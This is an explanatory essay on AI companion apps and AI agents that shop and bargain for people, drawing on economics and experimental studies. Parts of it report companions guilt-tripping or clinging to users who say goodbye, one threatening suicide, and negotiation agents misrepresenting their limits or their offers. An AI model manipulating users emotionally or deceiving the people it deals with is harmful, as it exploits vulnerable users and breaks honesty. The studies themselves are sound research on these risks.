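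The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an AI companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. In the five most popular, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the companion grabbing their arm. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no extras at the time, never used manipulation.

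Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But the audit cannot show whether the other companies told their apps to manipulate users. The manipulative replies could come from instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from the characters, many of which users create.

Other features are clearly the companies' own work. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five apps screen by screen and recorded 276 instances of *dark patterns*, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Linky put its daily rewards on the page that sells subscriptions. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacted happily when the user bought things for it. When the researchers told each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it,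 Nomi's companion begged them to stay, while HiWaifu's character walked away. These were single messages, so they don't show how often each app responds this way.

### What the appeals do to people

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, or one with a neutral farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

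| Companion's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

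All five messages kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. The message that promised one more thing kept them there by making them curious. The other four drew polite replies more often than annoyed ones, though anger also led people to write more. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute or so is a small loss, and part of the difference is natural because "one more thing", unlike a farewell, invites a reply. A follow-up experiment found that the tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. It works without a profile of the user or a long relationship. The user only has to believe that the companion has something worth hearing, and the app can create that belief whether or not it is true.

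The table's last column bears on the argument that fear of losing customers keeps providers honest. People say they would leave an app that grabs or clings. But the most effective message made them no more likely to quit than the neutral farewell did, so a company that tested both would have a strong commercial reason to keep it. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data are a little more encouraging, because readers rated the message as more manipulative than the neutral one, though they didn't hold it against the app. A 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity does less to keep people talking when they suspect manipulation.

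People in these experiments had only just started using the chatbot. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another spent her mornings swearing to a companion that she really loved it, because it kept asking. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself, and she is now afraid to try another. A different user had created that companion, based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the company may not have intended the threat.

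The companions' knowledge of people was also part of their appeal. One participant said she grew fonder of her companion as it learned more about her. Another took it as a sign of real care when hers brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before. Such memory can make a companion both more comforting and harder to leave. Several participants did find their companions comforting, including one who thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health and another who stopped feeling lonely on a trip.

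Chen and Hiniker recruited mainly through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so we can't tell from their interviews how common any of this is. But the interviews do show why the usual test of a good product, whether customers keep coming back, works badly here. By that test, the woman who swore her love every morning would count as a satisfied user.

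## Do people get a fair deal when AI agents bargain for them?

A *buyer agent* is meant to serve the user by searching, negotiating or trading on her behalf, unlike an AI companion that keeps her talking to benefit the company behind it. The buyer agent may face a *seller agent* working for the other side. Each side has a reason to hide the worst terms it would accept, and this secrecy prevents some deals that would benefit both, however well they bargain.

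Suppose the most a buyer would pay for a used bicycle and the least its owner would accept are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each person knows only their own figure. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that in situations like this, no method of bargaining achieves every trade that would benefit both sides unless an outsider subsidises it.

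It is hard to give both people a reason to be honest. Suppose the buyer and the owner each state a figure. If the buyer's is higher, the buyer pays the owner's figure and the owner receives the buyer's. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each person's price depends only on what the other states. But if the buyer states $80 and the owner $50, the buyer pays $50 and the owner receives $80, so someone else has to supply the missing $30. A more sophisticated scheme would also need outside money.

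Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme for the bicycle lets the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. About 44% of the worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the scheme still captures about 84% of the possible surplus. The two can achieve this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In the best equilibrium, a buyer who values the bicycle at $60 bids only about $48 and an owner who would accept $45 asks for $55, so they miss a deal worth $15.

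*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only when the gains from trade are uncertain. If everyone knew that the buyer's value was above $50 and the owner's was below $50, they could always trade at $50.

### What it costs to reveal a limit

Under the best scheme, the buyer and the owner gain about $7 each on average, counting the cases where they fail to trade. If the owner learns the buyer's value and can make a single final offer, he asks for a price just below her value whenever it is higher than his own, and she accepts. Every worthwhile trade then takes place, and the average total gain rises from about $14 to nearly $17, but the buyer's share falls from about $7 to almost nothing.

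If both revealed their values honestly and split the gain, each would average more than $8. But either could then do better by misstating their own value, which brings back the original problem.

Someone who delegates bargaining to an AI agent has to tell it things she would hide from the seller. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. Her agent needs the higher figure so that it can reject any price above it, but if the seller's agent got that figure, it could use it to ask for more.

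### How well do AI agents negotiate?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain in a simulated supply chain. A manufacturer that makes a product for $30 a unit sells it to a shop that charges customers $60. Only the shop knows whether expected demand is about 40 or 80 units. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

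In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, losing most of the rest by agreeing on the wrong quantity. That share is higher than the 84% for the bicycle, but the task was easier because a profitable deal always existed and ideal bargainers would, in theory, capture nearly all of the surplus.

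The agents were slow, however, taking 2.98 rounds on average compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. Liang and Xu gave each side a patience figure, the share of its gain that it kept after each extra round. A side with a figure of 0.9 lost 10% of its gain per extra round, and a side with 0.4 lost 60%. The agents lost a further 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the patience figures. This estimate may be far too pessimistic for a shopper whose agent can exchange several offers in seconds. It is more realistic for a company whose managers have to approve each offer.

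Weaker models also accepted deals that lost money for their own side, despite instructions not to. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations for the three older models, 0.6% for the mid-range ones and none for the flagships. Among the older models, the rate ranged from 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one that can reason before answering, to 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini. In about four-fifths of these bad deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. A company can catch such mistakes with an automatic profit check, but a person buying a sofa has no profit to calculate, so she has to give her agent a spending limit instead.

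### Patience and the split

The models' ability had much less effect on how the two sides divided the surplus. When the buyer's patience figure was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 70.9% of the surplus. When the figures were reversed, buyers got 40.2%. Theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so the agents divided the surplus more evenly than predicted.

Liang and Xu calculated how much of the variation in how the surplus was split came from patience, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer. Together, these four factors explained only about 15% of the variation, and patience accounted for 90% of that. The company that made the model also seems to have mattered. Buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus when OpenAI's models bargained against themselves, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

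A user can tell her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry, even though she can't change how a company trained its model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people often gain by delegating to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. With AI agents, they can choose the negotiator's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. For example, if both sides chose very stubborn agents, the agents might never agree.

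There is some evidence so far that AI agents can bargain firmly without losing deals. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Neither side knew the other's limit or even whether a deal was possible. The most successful model opened far from its own limit and conceded gradually. It got the highest share of the surplus and also reached deals at the highest rate. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer. But some of the firm model's opponents gave way easily, so the results might differ in a market where everyone used it.

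### When the seller learns how badly the buyer needs a deal

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a supplier agent gains from knowing more about a purchaser. In some negotiations, the supplier knew only its own cost. In others, it also got a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, or confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier. In the last version, it also learned the purchaser's exact budget.

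The supplier did best when it knew the buyer's budget. In a market with a cost of 40 and a budget of 120, its share of the surplus peaked at 56%, which means a price of about 85 instead of the 80 that would split the surplus equally. In a second market, with a cost of 70 and a budget of 150, its share peaked at 68%, for a price of about 124 instead of 110.

Less complete information had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first market and raised it in the second. When the supplier had confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, the two almost never reached agreement in the second market. A supplier that knows this but doesn't know the purchaser's budget might ask for more than the purchaser can pay, leaving both with nothing. But the drop in agreements may have been chance, since each condition had only three runs, and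 the published data don't show which runs belong to which condition.

A larger set of experiments found that agents could do better by knowing less, the opposite of what theory predicts. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer got between 58% and 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them.

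The uninformed agents knew only a range for the other side's limit, and they tended to open near the end of the range that favored them. About two-thirds of the time, the other side could not profitably accept this first offer. The informed agents made less extreme first offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a good deal was available. They also misled the other side about their own limits (one seller that could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price"), but gained nothing from it.

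Users can't count on this restraint. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to maximise its own profit, and it bargained harder and less honestly. With one training method, the trained seller got untrained buyers to pay more on average than the goods were worth to them. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the possible surplus.

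Erdogan and colleagues studied the effect of giving both agents more information, using ten recent models that again bargained against copies of themselves. With partial information, the agents learned only a broad fact, such as whether a profitable price existed or how the other side ranked the goods. With full information, they learned everyone's exact values and costs.

| Game and model | What the figures measure | Partial information | Full information |
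|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping goods, GPT-6 Sol | Share of possible gain | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of possible gain | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Haggling over one item, GPT-5.1 | Negotiations that end in a deal | 70.0% | 93.3% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of possible gain | 94.6% | 64.1% |

Full information helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better swaps. GPT-6 Sol already found good ones with partial information. Full information led it to make more counteroffers that gave it a larger share of a smaller total. With ten kinds of goods to swap instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with full information.

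In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. When they knew everyone's values, sellers asked for more and, with most models, buyers offered less, so many pairs that would have gained from trading did not trade.

The extra deals GPT-5.1 made in the haggling game were very uneven. On the researchers' measure of balance, its average deal went from the equivalent of a 70–30 split to about 94–6. The split also depended on who made the offer. With full information and only one offer allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Agents could also describe such demands misleadingly. In a swapping game, one GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" when it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a better deal.

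Full information worked much better when it went to a mediator, with nearly optimal results. The mediator proposed swaps to maximise the total gain, and either side could refuse them. In the same markets, agents that bargained directly did better with partial information. A user might therefore be safer telling her limit to a mediator than to the seller, as long as the mediator is neutral.

### How a buyer agent can give away its user's limit

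A seller may be able to work out a buyer's spending limit from the way the buyer's agent shops. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI agents shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers willing to pay from $50 to $500. Some agents got a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants strong noise cancellation, but no dollar figure. Other agents got only a maximum budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret. Each agent talked to a seller agent for up to four turns, and a separate model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

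For every extra dollar the consumer was supposed to be willing to pay, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the agent had a description and by 21 cents when it had only a secret budget. The average error was $48 with a description and $92 with a budget.

The agents revealed this information by shopping as their consumers would. An agent shopping for a student on a tight budget might deliberate over a $40 difference, while one shopping for a hi-fi enthusiast would ask about sound quality. Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, and the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar. When they instead removed the financial language from the original descriptions, it rose by 85 cents. Telling the agent to keep the information secret would not solve this, because the agent reveals it without ever stating it.

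The experiment probably exaggerates how well a seller could estimate what real customers would pay. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular price level, so the test shows that one language model can recognise the kind of customer another is portraying. Two real consultants with the same travel habits may value headphones very differently. An error of $48 is large for someone who would pay only $50. Since the estimates were made after the conversations, the experiment doesn't show what a seller would have charged.

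Still, a rough estimate can be enough for personalised pricing. The obvious protection is to tell the agent only a budget, but then it knows less about which headphones would suit its user. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an anonymous intermediary, rotating the profiles that agents use, or combining information across users, all of which would make the shopping less personal.

### Does a stronger agent get a better deal?

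Two users may also have agents of very different ability. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 sell to the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. As a seller, GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller model partly by holding out longer.

Ability predicted the outcome less well when the models came from different companies. Against the other two flagships, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer got 91.4%, which seems to have had more to do with its weakness as a seller than its skill as a buyer. Someone choosing an agent would learn little from tests of a model against itself.

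Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal ability by having them trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods based on only one. In that version, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

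For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was around an eighth of the price. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented its owner and for $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

The participants did not seem to notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results from all four versions before answering, whereas a real customer would see only one.

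None of the deals that Haiku made went ahead, so the price gaps are partly based on agreements that nobody carried out. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, who may be gentler opponents than a company trying to maximise its profit. Even so, the results show why satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent bargained well. Someone who sells an unwanted bicycle for $38 is probably better off without it, and has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for an agent to bargain for them.

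Telling an agent to be tough did not make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers did not sell for significantly more once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Patience did have a large effect in the supply-chain study, but both agents in that study knew the exact patience figures, which gave the less patient side a clear reason to concede.

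### When do two agents' rules allow a deal?

Instead of telling an agent to be tough, a user could give it an explicit rule about how much of the value she must keep. Xie models what happens when the seller does the same. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of what it thinks the product is worth to her, and the buyer's agent insists on a share σ of its own estimate. If the two estimates are *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ, they can trade only when:

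(1 − η) × *m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ) × *m*ᵦ

The left side is the price the seller's agent offers, and the right side is the most the buyer's agent will accept. Suppose both rules leave the traveller 20% of a hotel room's value. The hotel's agent estimates that the room is worth $200 to her and offers it for $160. Her agent estimates that it is worth $180 and will pay at most $144, so there is no deal. If the room costs the hotel $120, the hotel and the traveller could both have gained at a price between $120 and $144. If her agent required only 10%, it would pay up to $162 and accept the offer.

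The agents can still agree on an unfair price. If both use the 20% rule and estimate that the room is worth $200 to the traveller, they will agree on $160. If it is worth only $150 to her, she will lose $10 even though both agents followed their rules.

Xie considers several things that an agent might prove to the other side:

- what its user or company authorised it to do
- which kinds of data it used
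- that the agreed program really produced the offer
- which transaction a later piece of feedback refers to

To verify a claim about a current price, the buyer's agent may need the first three proofs. In Xie's simplest model, their coverage rates multiply, so if each proof covers 90% of what it should, the three together cover only about 73%.

In the example, the agents disagree about what the room is worth, so proof that the hotel's agent followed its 20% rule would not lead to a deal. Evidence of what the hotel's agent knows might, because the traveller's agent would accept $160 if it were convinced that the room was worth $200 to the traveller. This would help her only if the evidence accurately reflected her own tastes. No proof of this kind can establish the room's true value to her, or whether her agent's instructions capture everything she wants.

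Proof can still change what people allow their agents to do. In Xie's model, buyers who can't check a seller's conduct give their agents rigid demands, which can block good deals, while better proof lets both sides give their agents more discretion. A seller that expects to deal with the same buyer again also has a reason to avoid asking too much, because an offer above the buyer's limit can make her agent less willing to deal in future, even if the agent rejects that offer. This requires the agent to know who made the offer. In principle, a system could record that an offer was too high without revealing the limit.

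However, sellers may provide too little proof, because they pay for it while some of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer have to check for themselves. They may also provide too much when it helps them justify a higher price.

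## Who keeps the gains once sellers adapt to AI assistants?

Most shopping involves no bargaining. The seller sets the price and writes the terms, and knows both far better than a customer who sees them once. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could remove much of the customer's disadvantage. An agent can read every contract and review, compare thousands of offers, and draw on millions of earlier transactions. This would help someone who buys a home once a decade deal with people who sell homes every day. Shahidi and colleagues expect the clearest gains where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit their usage. Hadfield and Koh add that easier search and better information can intensify competition.

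This already seems to work for hidden fees. In *drip pricing*, sellers first show a low price and add mandatory fees later. In a randomised experiment, 1,608 people bought real gift cards in an online marketplace, using $15 that the researchers gave them. Drip pricing raised the average price they paid for the same card by up to about 10%. Some participants had an automated assistant that flagged a cheaper offer for an identical card and linked to it. The assistant made overpayment 63% less common, enough that sellers would have earned more by showing the full price from the start.

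Gift cards are an easy case because the tool only had to compare total prices for identical goods. But hidden fees also matter in larger markets. In a field experiment on the ticket site StubHub, *Price Salience and Product Choice* found that people bought fewer and lower-quality tickets when they saw the fees upfront. Hiding the fees had made prices hard to compare and led people to spend more.

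These results show how a tool affects its users when sellers don't change their behavior. Sellers who lose fee revenue can raise other prices, and people without an assistant pay those prices too.

### How careless customers subsidise careful ones

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competition may not eliminate hidden fees. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and each guest ends up paying $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the hotel's revenue down to its costs, so it advertises the room for $80.

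A rival could charge $100, make the extras free, and warn everyone about the first hotel's fees. But a guest who heeded the warning could still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If she values avoiding that inconvenience at $10, the room effectively costs her $90, so she has no reason to switch to the rival. Educated customers are less profitable, so no hotel gains by educating them, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

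An assistant can protect guests without any hotel's help, but the hotel still has to cover its costs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the $20 is now a pure fee that an assistant can cancel with no effort, while guests without one overlook it. The hotel breaks even at these prices:

| Guests with an assistant | Advertised price | Cost with an assistant | Cost without one |
|---|---|---|---|
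| None | $80 | – | $100 |
| A quarter | $85 | $85 | $105 |
| Half | $90 | $90 | $110 |
| All | $100 | $100 | – |

The first guest to get an assistant saves $20. Once half the guests have one, those guests each save only $10, and everyone else pays $10 more than before. A hotel that charged a flat $100 would save the unassisted guests money, but they compare only advertised prices and choose the hotel advertising $90. When all guests have an assistant, the advertised price matches what they pay, but nobody pays less than they did at the start.

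Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, describe the same kind of subsidy in banking, where fees for unauthorised overdrafts can pay for better deals for customers who avoid them. They call this subsidy arguably unfair.

However, careful customers can also protect careless ones. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2014) surveys models of both effects. In one, some buyers always find the cheapest seller and the rest pick a seller at random. Suppose the product is worth $100 to everyone and costs nothing to make. If nobody compares prices, every seller charges $100. If half the buyers compare and there are two sellers, the average price is about $45 for those who compare and $55 for those who don't. In this model, assistants that compare prices would save money even for people who don't have one.

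More competition does not necessarily help buyers who don't compare prices. With four sellers instead of two, buyers who compare pay about $35 on average and the others pay about $65. Each seller now has less chance of being the cheapest, so it has more reason to charge a high price to customers who don't compare.

The effect on people without assistants depends on what the assistants do. Comparing advertised prices puts downward pressure on a price that everybody pays, while cancelling a fee reduces the seller's revenue, which the seller may recover by charging other customers more. Price comparison also stops protecting people without assistants if sellers can recognise assistants, since sellers could then offer low prices to assisted buyers and charge everyone else $100.

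### A simulated car-rental market

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested how these effects might combine. They built 30 simulated markets in which language models played 200 renters, the renters' assistants and six car-rental companies. A rental cost a company $80 a day, but the companies advertised rates of about $70 and made up the difference with two fees. One was a charge of up to $15 for returning the car without refuelling, and no software could refuel the car for the renter. The other was a charge of up to $12 for a preselected add-on, which an assistant could cancel online.

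Each market first ran without assistants. Half the renters then got one, and the researchers compared the results when companies had to keep their old prices and fees with the results when they could change them. To measure each group's gain or loss, they also ran each market with the same renters and random events but no assistants at any point.

Assistants saved their users $13.7 a day when companies could not respond and $8.7 when companies could. Renters were spending about $100 a day, so the lasting saving was about 9%. People who never had an assistant spent an average of $0.4 a day more, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.6 less to $1.3 more.

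Huang and Xiao had forecast a much stronger response from the companies, using a simpler simulation in which renters, assistants and companies followed fixed rules.

| After companies adapted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily saving for users | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Lost fee revenue that companies recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra daily cost to people without assistants | $3.6 | $0.4 |

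The last result is less certain than the pooled figure makes it look. In the first 10 markets, people without assistants paid $1.7 a day more, with an interval that just excluded zero. In the next 20, they paid $0.3 less. The pooled data rule out an extra cost as large as the one forecast, but not a small one.

Only part of the users' $8.7 saving came from avoiding fees. Lower bills accounted for $5.0, and the other $3.7 came from getting a car at all. Without assistants, these renters failed to complete a booking on about 15% of days and had to spend $120 on taxis. With assistants, this almost never happened.

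Renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals, so lack of information wasn't their main problem. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the figure rose to 97%. With one that could only give advice and reminders, it rose to 93%. A clear plan therefore helped nearly as much as handing over the task.

### Why the companies' fees decided who paid

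In the hotel example, the hotel keeps its fee and raises its advertised price. The companies in Huang and Xiao's study also raised their rates, but they cut their fees, and about one time in five they charged no fee at all. When a company dropped its fee, people without assistants benefited too. They paid for the add-on in 30 percentage points fewer rentals, and the savings roughly offset the higher rates.

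The researchers then ran other versions of the market, changing which models played each role and who set the fees. People without assistants tended to lose where fees had been high before assistants arrived, and to gain where fees had been low. Most of the individual results could have been due to chance, but the two clearest fit this pattern. In the rule-based forecast, where unassisted renters had been paying $12.7 a day in fees, they lost $3.6. In a version with a different family of language models, where fees were much lower, they saved $4.7.

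Replacing only the model that played the companies, with the same renters and assistants, transformed the market. The new companies mostly followed the advice of an automated pricing tool, which all the companies had, and charged no fees 87% of the time.

In six markets, the researchers also announced that the pricing tool would set the fees. Companies charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. The saving from having an assistant fell from $10.4 to $5.1 a day over the whole run, partly because renters with assistants now spent $3.8 a day more. Like the careful hotel guests, they had been getting a low rate that other people's fees helped to pay for, and they had now lost that subsidy.

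### Would real customers fare as well?

Huang and Xiao cite a study of real online shoppers in which only 0.1% to 1% opened a software licence, whereas 82.5% of the simulated renters read the terms. They had set a limit in advance on how much the renters should read, and the language model exceeded it. They continued under a fallback plan, also set in advance, and describe their renters as tireless readers who fail to act.

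The companies probably behaved better because the simulated renters read the terms. A company could earn a transparency badge by listing both fees openly and leaving the cancellation process clear. The renters treated the badge as worth about $6.50, and nearly all the companies had one. Companies would have less reason to earn it if customers never read the terms. When the researchers used rule-based renters who did not read them, companies obstructed cancellation at half the storefronts, and people without assistants paid an estimated $5.6 a day more. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, but it comes from the version in which customers' reading habits were most realistic.

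The $3.7 saving from completed bookings is also doubtful, because it depends on how often a language model fails to finish booking a car. People forget to book too, but perhaps not on 15% of the days when they need a car. The companies were still adjusting their prices at the end, so the $8.7 saving might have changed if the simulation had run longer.

Sellers can also stop assistants from working. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) reports that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers against tools that help consumers, and that Amazon is now using them successfully against AI shopping agents. In March 2026, a US federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser assistant from helping people shop on Amazon, according to Wu's (2026) legal commentary.

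A platform that keeps out other companies' assistants can still offer its own. Shahidi and colleagues call such assistants "bowling-shoe" agents, because the platform provides them as a bowling alley provides shoes. They are convenient and can use the platform's data, but they may steer people towards options the platform prefers, and they cannot easily compare its prices with those elsewhere.

### When better search weakens competition

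Even without hidden fees or blocked assistants, better search does not always lower prices. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted. When products differ, an assistant that finds the one a customer likes best may make her less willing to accept a cheaper substitute.

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could improve search. It could let a customer check the same facts about each seller with less effort, or let her find out more before she buys. When the sellers in the model are of the same type and set their own prices, easier search never makes customers worse off in the main equilibrium, but more informative search can, because it weakens competition.

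Suppose two caterers look equally suitable, so a customer would choose the cheaper one. Her agent then asks about a guest's allergy and learns that only one can provide a safe meal. That saves her from a bad choice, but the suitable caterer no longer has to undercut the other. Whether she gains overall depends on how much that caterer raises its price.

More informative search can also make later customers worse off if they learn too little from what the agent found. If the platform records only that a caterer failed a check, later customers can't tell whether the caterer was unsuitable for one guest's allergy or had no free dates. In the model, customers can therefore give up on a useful seller. Reporting which check failed solves this problem in one version of the model.

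*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows how a shortlist can have a similar effect on prices. It models an online shop that sells two of three products. An AI assistant gives each customer a shortlist of the two products that suit her best, including the one sold elsewhere. This can lead the seller of the middle-quality product to keep its price high, even though the shortlist seems to increase competition.

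For example, suppose an assistant shows mid-range headphones to 100 people. For 60 of them, the alternative is a premium pair, and they would pay up to $105 for the mid-range one. For the other 40, the alternative is a basic pair, and they would pay only up to $60. If the headphones cost almost nothing to make, the seller earns $6,300 by charging $105 and selling to the first group, but only $6,000 by charging $60 and selling to everyone. So it charges $105, and the maker of the basic pair faces less competition for the other 40.

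An accurate shortlist can also lead someone to a worse choice. Guo and colleagues assume that people pay too much attention to whichever feature stands out in a comparison. Suppose a shopper used to buy premium headphones, which are worth $200 to her, for $150. Her assistant now shows her the same pair for $145, next to a mid-range pair that is worth $150 to her and costs $105. The assistant ranks the premium pair first because it is still the better deal. But she focuses on the $40 price difference and buys the cheaper pair, so she gains $45 instead of the earlier $50. Letting an agent choose for her would avoid this mistake. But using agents can still leave customers worse off overall, because sellers may raise prices once an agent gives full weight to differences in quality.

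Accuracy may be a poor guide to how well customers do, even when the agent makes the whole decision. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a language model choose between two sellers' subscription contracts with complicated charges. The model picked the best option 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each contract. If sellers' offers stayed fixed, customers did better with the calculator.

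Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions sellers would choose if they knew how each version responded. In the worst equilibrium for customers, their surplus was 53 units with verified totals and 33 with the calculator. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make them on the offers most profitable for sellers. The ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning recalculated the equilibria with different samples of contracts.

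### Shared biases give sellers and platforms one target

Hadfield and Koh note that assistants' mistakes would barely distort market prices if the mistakes were independent and cancelled out on average, and if each customer was too small to affect prices. But millions of people may use the same few models, so their assistants could all make the same mistake at once. A trick that works on a popular assistant could therefore work against nearly all of its users, even if it would have fooled only some of them shopping on their own.

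One such weakness may be sensitivity to the order of a list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose products from the top half of a page 77% of the time. By contrast, in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, putting sponsored titles at the top of the search results had almost no effect on people's choices.

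Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent with biases of this kind. The platform decided how much sellers' payments counted in its rankings, and sellers decided how far to tailor their descriptions to the agent. Both learned by trial and error what earned them the most. Consumer surplus was measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The changes below are relative to a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not use such tactics.

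| Who learned | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers acting alone helped buyers. Better products had higher profit margins, so their makers could spend more on descriptions that appealed to the agent, and the platform's ranking still put good products first. Once the platform sold the top positions, worse sellers could buy those spots, where their descriptions had the most influence. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

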